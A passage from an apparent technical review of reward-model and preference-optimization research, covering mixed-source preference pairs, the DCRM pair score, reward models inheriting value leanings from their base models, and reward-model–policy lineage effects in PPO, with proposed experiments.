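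In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) ran a similar test with two unrelated generators and added same-model pairs. They collected responses to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained three small policies with DPO. The generators were Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B for the two Llama policies, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for the Gemma policy. A reward model labelled every dataset except the one labelled by source, where the stronger generator's response was always marked as preferred. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

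| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Policy's own, best and worst of five | 22.4% | 22.8% | 27.0% |
| Stronger generator only, best and worst of five | 15.9% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Mistral only, best and worst of five | 15.5% | 19.4% | 23.0% |
| Both generators, widest gap between five responses from each | 16.2% | 21.7% | 24.4% |
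| Both generators, one response from each | 14.1% | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| Same responses, labels fixed by source | 13.3% | 10.3% or 17.8% | 16.8% |

The paper gives two different figures for the Llama 3.2 policy in the last row, but both are below the 20.0% it reached with the reward model's labels. All three policies did worse when the label depended only on the source, even though the responses were the same. For the Llama policies, the reward model preferred the stronger generator's response in about 70% of pairs and reversed the label in the rest. Those reversals could have helped by correcting wrong labels, by making authorship less predictive of the label, or both.

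Huang and Goyal conclude that same-model pairs work better than pairs from different models. But their same-model pairs were the best and worst of five responses, while their ordinary mixed pairs used only one response from each model. A fairer comparison is with the mixed pairs chosen for the widest gap between five responses from each generator. These did slightly better than pairs from either generator alone for Llama 2, and fell between the two for the other policies. So on general chat, mixing two authors did little harm when a judge set the labels and the pairs were selected equally carefully. The policy's own responses had a clear advantage for Llama 2 and a smaller one for the Gemma policy, which suggests the benefit came from on-policy data rather than from a shared author.

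A language model compared each policy's answers before and after training and named the three most prominent differences. For Llama 2, 29 to 30% of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality, such as correctness or helpfulness, after training on same-model pairs. The share was 29% after training on mixed pairs labelled by the reward model, and 19% when the labels were fixed by source. The policy trained on source-based labels had picked up some of Gemma's habits instead. Five of the ten tokens that became most frequent in its answers were parts of emojis, which were also more common in the chosen responses. In a separate experiment, the same Llama model learned to prefer human solutions to its own on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and it began to repeat nonsensical calculations full of digits.

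The title refers to a score for picking better pairs, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-})-0.5}{e+p+1}.$$

Here $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other, and $p$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the starting policy. A pair scores highly if one response is much better than the other but the two are otherwise similar. With the same ten responses per prompt, choosing mixed pairs by DCRM instead of by the reward gap alone raised the win rate from 16.2% to 16.8% for Llama 2, from 21.7% to 24.5% for Llama 3.2 and from 24.4% to 26.1% for Gemma. Irrelevant differences seem to do some harm even when a judge sets the labels, though much less than fixing the labels by source does.

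### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No study has varied authorship, label accuracy and on-policy sampling one at a time. An experiment could do this with a stronger and a weaker generator and questions whose answers a program can check. With enough samples per question, both generators will produce some right and some wrong answers, so every label can be correct regardless of which generator wrote the response.

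To test whether policies learn authorship instead of correctness, an experiment could train them on two datasets with the same questions, the same two styles and equally accurate labels. In the one-sided pairs, the stronger generator would always write the right answer and the weaker one the wrong answer, so authorship would predict every label. In the balanced pairs, each generator would write the right answer half the time, so authorship would not help predict the label. If policies did worse with the one-sided pairs, learning authorship would be to blame. Equally poor results with both datasets would have another cause.

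Same-model pairs from both generators, each pair with one right and one wrong answer, would show whether differences in style do harm even when they don't predict the label. Pairs of right and wrong answers from the policy itself would then show how much on-policy data helps. A dataset with random labels is also necessary, because Lee and colleagues' policy improved even when the labels favoured wrong answers.

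Benchmark scores alone would not be enough to interpret the results. The most informative test of a reward model uses new pairs in which the weaker generator's answer is right and the stronger one's is wrong. The reward model would get all of these pairs wrong if it had learned to recognise only authorship and not correctness. For a policy, the researchers should also count how often it adopts the stronger generator's greetings, formatting and self-descriptions. A safety version of the experiment would need people to label the responses, because the policies that did worst in *More is Less* had learned from pairs whose safety nobody had compared.

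## Whether a reward model is neutral about traits its pairs never varied

A reward model will score responses that lack a trait even if no training pair showed whether judges like that trait. This happens, for example, when the policy starts to lose the trait or when a developer uses the reward model on another model's text.

One view is that the reward model is neutral about such a trait. No pair rewards or penalises the trait, so any score the model gives it is due to chance in one training run and would average out to zero over many runs. The opposing view is that the reward model keeps its base model's bias for or against the trait. If so, every reward model built on the same base shares that bias, and retraining with a new random seed doesn't remove it.

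A small calculation shows how either could be true. Suppose the base model turns each response into a list of numbers $h$, and developers train only a new final layer $w$, which starts at zero. Each training step adds some multiple of the difference in $h$ between a chosen and a rejected response, so the trained layer is $w=\sum_i a_i\,\Delta h_i$. If adding the trait to a response changes $h$ by $t$, it changes the score by

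$$w\cdot t=\sum_i a_i\,(\Delta h_i\cdot t).$$

When $t$ is at right angles to every difference in the training data, the change is zero and the reward model is neutral. But praise may overlap with warmth in the base model. If training puts a weight of 2 on warmth and the overlap is 0.3, praise gains 0.6. In another base model with an overlap of −0.1, praise loses 0.2. The same pairs would then push one reward model toward praise and the other away from it, even though praise never varied within a pair.

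### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced exhaustive token search to find out what reward models favour. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. Sorting the scores ranks the whole vocabulary, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a generator writes.

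They applied the method to ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Four used Google's Gemma 2 as the base model and six used versions of Meta's Llama 3. The choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked the tokens. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

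Christian and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list contains words about agency, meaning a person's own goals and abilities, such as "success" and "skills". Another contains words about communion, meaning relationships with others, such as "family" and "friends". The researchers scored these words on the same ten reward models, using 27 versions of the "greatest thing" question and 27 that asked for the worst thing instead.

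On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. This reversal is a useful check, because a reward model that gave high scores to words like "love" regardless of the question would also rank them highly as the worst thing in the world.

The Llama group leaned toward agency only relative to the Gemma group. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama group averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma group averaged five communion words and no agency words. The differences between the groups were of medium size by the usual statistical convention.

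The results were less consistent for a second set of word lists, which covered five moral values. On positive questions, the Llama group ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma group ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative questions, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same whether the question was about the best or the worst thing, so they may reflect how the models score the words themselves more than which values they favor.

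### Tracing the leaning to the base models

The same split appears in the language models that these reward models started from. Christian and colleagues took 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists and compared how likely a small Gemma model and a small Llama model were to give each one as an answer. On positive questions, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed on negative questions. This held for both the chat versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

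They also searched for the largest differences between the two models without choosing the words in advance. As in the derivation of DPO, the log-ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as a reward, the one that would turn the first model into the second. Used directly, it gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

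$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p),$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. Suppose a fragment of code has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama. Its log-ratio is 6.9, while a word with probabilities of 10% and 40% has a log-ratio of only 1.4. After weighting, the word scores 0.35 and the fragment almost nothing.

To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". On prompts formatted like the training prompts, those ten words scored highest. When the researchers compared the original Gemma with Llama, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model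 size.

A reward model can't inherit these probabilities directly because it no longer has the layer that produces them. The leaning must pass through the network's internal representations, perhaps through overlaps like the one between praise and warmth. The study did not examine the mechanism.

### Training on identical pairs

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, and trained both on the same pairs with the same settings. One dataset was Skywork, with about 77,000 pairs. The others were subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection.

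On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first measurement, narrowed over the next few, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without ever closing. The first measurement came after 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, so even the widest gap had persisted through 16,000 comparisons.

Across the full set of runs, the source of the pairs had little effect on the gap, but the gap shrank as the number of pairs increased. The researchers estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it.

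Two further comparisons suggest that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. A reward model based on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma one, and its gap with the other two remained after 106,000 pairs. On Skywork, its leaning did not shrink during training and may have grown. The researchers also found a large gap between public Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The developers of those models had kept the base model's text-producing layer and added a penalty to preserve its ability to write. These choices may also have preserved its leanings, so the persistent gap can't be attributed to the base model alone.

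The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. The researchers trained with LoRA, and full training might erase more. The plots of the gap during training use a single question. One-word answers are also very different from what reward models normally score, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in slightly longer answers.

### How close this comes to a trait that never varied

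These experiments show that reward models trained on identical pairs can have different values, and that the difference depends on the base model. They don't show what happens to a trait that never varied within a pair, because the pairs came from mixed sources and nobody held agency or communion constant in them.

Changes in the scores during training suggest that the pairs did contain some evidence about both traits. The Gemma reward model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama reward model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy". The two models had opposite starting points and moved towards each other, which a weak signal in the pairs would explain.

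The study is therefore evidence about inherited leanings when the signal is weak. A leaning would probably last at least as long with no signal to correct it, but this is an extrapolation. If correcting a leaning takes 5,000 pairs that differ in the trait, and 5% of pairs differ, then 100,000 pairs are enough. If one model shows the trait in 99.9% of its responses, about 0.2% of pairs from that model differ, and the correction takes 2.5 million pairs.

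The experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues comes closer in one respect. For their dialogue task, they used half of Anthropic's first batch of 44,000 comparisons, in which one model had written every response. They had the reward models score responses from a different model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When they took the response that one reward model scored highest in a set, reward models from other pretraining runs gave it significantly lower scores than reward models from the same run did. The gap did not disappear with larger models.

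The starting network influenced what same-model pairs had left undetermined, even though the pretraining runs differed only in their random seed. But the researchers did not measure any particular trait, and differences between seeds are arbitrary. Their result fits a neutral reward model with accidental scores and one with an inherited leaning equally well, since in both cases different starting networks could lead to different scores.

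Evidence from policies supports the same conclusion as the study of agency and communion. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how models balance honesty and kindness. In one scenario, someone asks a baking expert about a cake that the expert privately rates at one to five stars, and the model picks the expert's reply from eight options. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's comparisons, using either DPO or reinforcement learning. The models' values shifted most in the first quarter of training, but the base model appeared to affect the final balance more than the dataset or training method.

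UltraFeedback's responses came from 17 models, while those in Anthropic's comparisons came from closely related ones. This makes the small effect of the dataset interesting, but the comparison is loosely controlled. The prompts and judges also differed, and the reinforcement learning runs all used the same ready-made reward model. It is also less surprising that a policy keeps its old values than that a reward model does, because a policy starts out as the base model and training usually penalises it for moving away.

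### An experiment on a trait held constant

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether a reward model is neutral about a trait that its training pairs never varied. A direct test would compare two datasets that share the same prompts, the same judge and one clearly defined trait, such as opening with praise for the question. In the first dataset, a single generator would write both responses to each prompt, and both would always open with praise. In the second, several generators would write the responses, and about half of the responses would open with praise. Researchers would then train reward models on each dataset, using several base models and several random seeds for each.

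Each reward model would then score new responses in two versions that are identical except for the praise. The difference between the two scores is the reward model's leaning on this trait. If reward models trained on the first dataset are neutral, their leanings should scatter around zero, and those that share a base model should be no more alike than those that don't. If they inherit leanings from their base models, those with the same base should agree with each other and differ from the rest. Reward models trained on the second dataset should all move towards the judge's preference.

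The judge would need a known preference about praise, or there would be no target for the second dataset to move the reward model towards. A third dataset, in which no response opens with praise, would help show whether a leaning arises from overlap with other rewarded traits, because such a leaning should look similar whether praise is always present or always absent. Researchers could also measure the probability each base model gives to an opening with praise, to see whether it predicts the reward model's leaning as it did for "Freedom" and "Love".

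### Reward models and policies from different lineages

If reward models inherit leanings, it may matter whether a reward model and the policy it trains share an origin. Malik and colleagues found a large effect of this kind while testing RewardBench 2, their benchmark of how often reward models pick the right answer. They used PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, to train the same policy separately with each of 17 reward models. That policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before preference training, averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability.

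The table shows reward models trained for one epoch at the same learning rate. The best-of-16 column gives the average test score when the reward model only picks one of 16 answers from the untrained policy.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Tülu 3's and Skywork's | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu 3's and Skywork's | 71.9 and 72.9 | 55.7 and 56.4 | 55.8 and 54.5 |
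| Tülu 3 | Tülu 3's | 59.1 and 60.0 | 53.0 and 53.6 | 60.3 and 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu 3's | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 | Skywork's | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward models based on Llama 3.1 Instruct did best on the benchmark and at picking among answers, but they barely improved the policy. The gap remained when the researchers loosened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Among the reward models based on Tülu 3 and trained on its preference data, those that scored from about 50 to 69 on the benchmark all brought the policy to around 60. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

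Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. Whatever caused the gap between the two lineages therefore arose after pretraining, unlike the split between agency and communion. The researchers did not test more distant lineages, because PPO is hard to set up when the policy and the reward model use different tokenizers.

One explanation is that a reward model built from Tülu 3 already represents the kind of text Tülu 3 writes, so it may judge that text more reliably. In another test, Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight models to 977 prompts. The reward models slightly favoured responses from their own base model or its relatives, similar to the bias of language-model judges towards their own family.

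Familiarity with the policy's initial writing can't be the whole explanation, though. The best-of-16 answers came from the same Tülu 3 policy, and the Llama-based reward models were better at choosing among them. Tülu 3's preference data also includes responses from Tülu 3, so the Llama-based reward models had been trained on its writing. If unfamiliar text is the problem, that text must appear later, once PPO has changed how the policy writes.

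The advantage of a shared lineage may also have a more worrying explanation. A reward model with the same origin as the policy may not penalize the policy's tone or its way of describing itself, so training can concentrate on accuracy, which the nine tests measure. A reward model from another lineage may push the policy towards a different manner, which uses up some of the limited movement the penalty allows without raising test scores. If so, part of the advantage comes from not correcting the policy's habits, and tests of ability would not reveal any resulting harm.

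Eisenstein and colleagues found some support for the idea of shared blind spots. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the responses that the others scored highest. Combining reward models from five different runs did not remove every shared error, and policies trained to be helpful still overused formulaic answer formats. Kim and Choi also found that hidden preferences passed detectably from judge to policy only within one model family. None of these experiments tested whether shared blind spots produce higher scores after PPO.

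A third possibility, which involves no difference in values, is that the reward model gives similar scores to all the responses a policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this makes reinforcement learning slow, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

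The variance depends on the same differences as a preference pair does:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y_1)-r(y_2))^2\big],$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two independent responses from the policy to one prompt. A trait with weight $w$ that appears in a share $p$ of responses, independently of everything else, adds $w^2p(1-p)$. If a reward model cares mostly about traits that the policy always shows, its scores will hardly vary.

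This fits two of the results. Picking the best of 16 answers depends only on their ranking, so small gaps between scores don't affect the choice. With the Llama-based reward models, the policy ended only 0.4 to 2.3 points above its starting score, as expected if training was slow. But Malik and colleagues did not report the variance of the scores, and a policy that had changed a great deal in ways the tests don't measure could have shown the same small gain.

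Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 Instruct as the policy. If lineage itself matters, the Llama-based reward models should now do better than the Tülu-based ones. Recording the variance of the scores throughout training would test the slow-learning explanation. To look for shared blind spots, researchers would also need to count the policy's habits before and after PPO, and have people or unrelated models judge those that didn't change.
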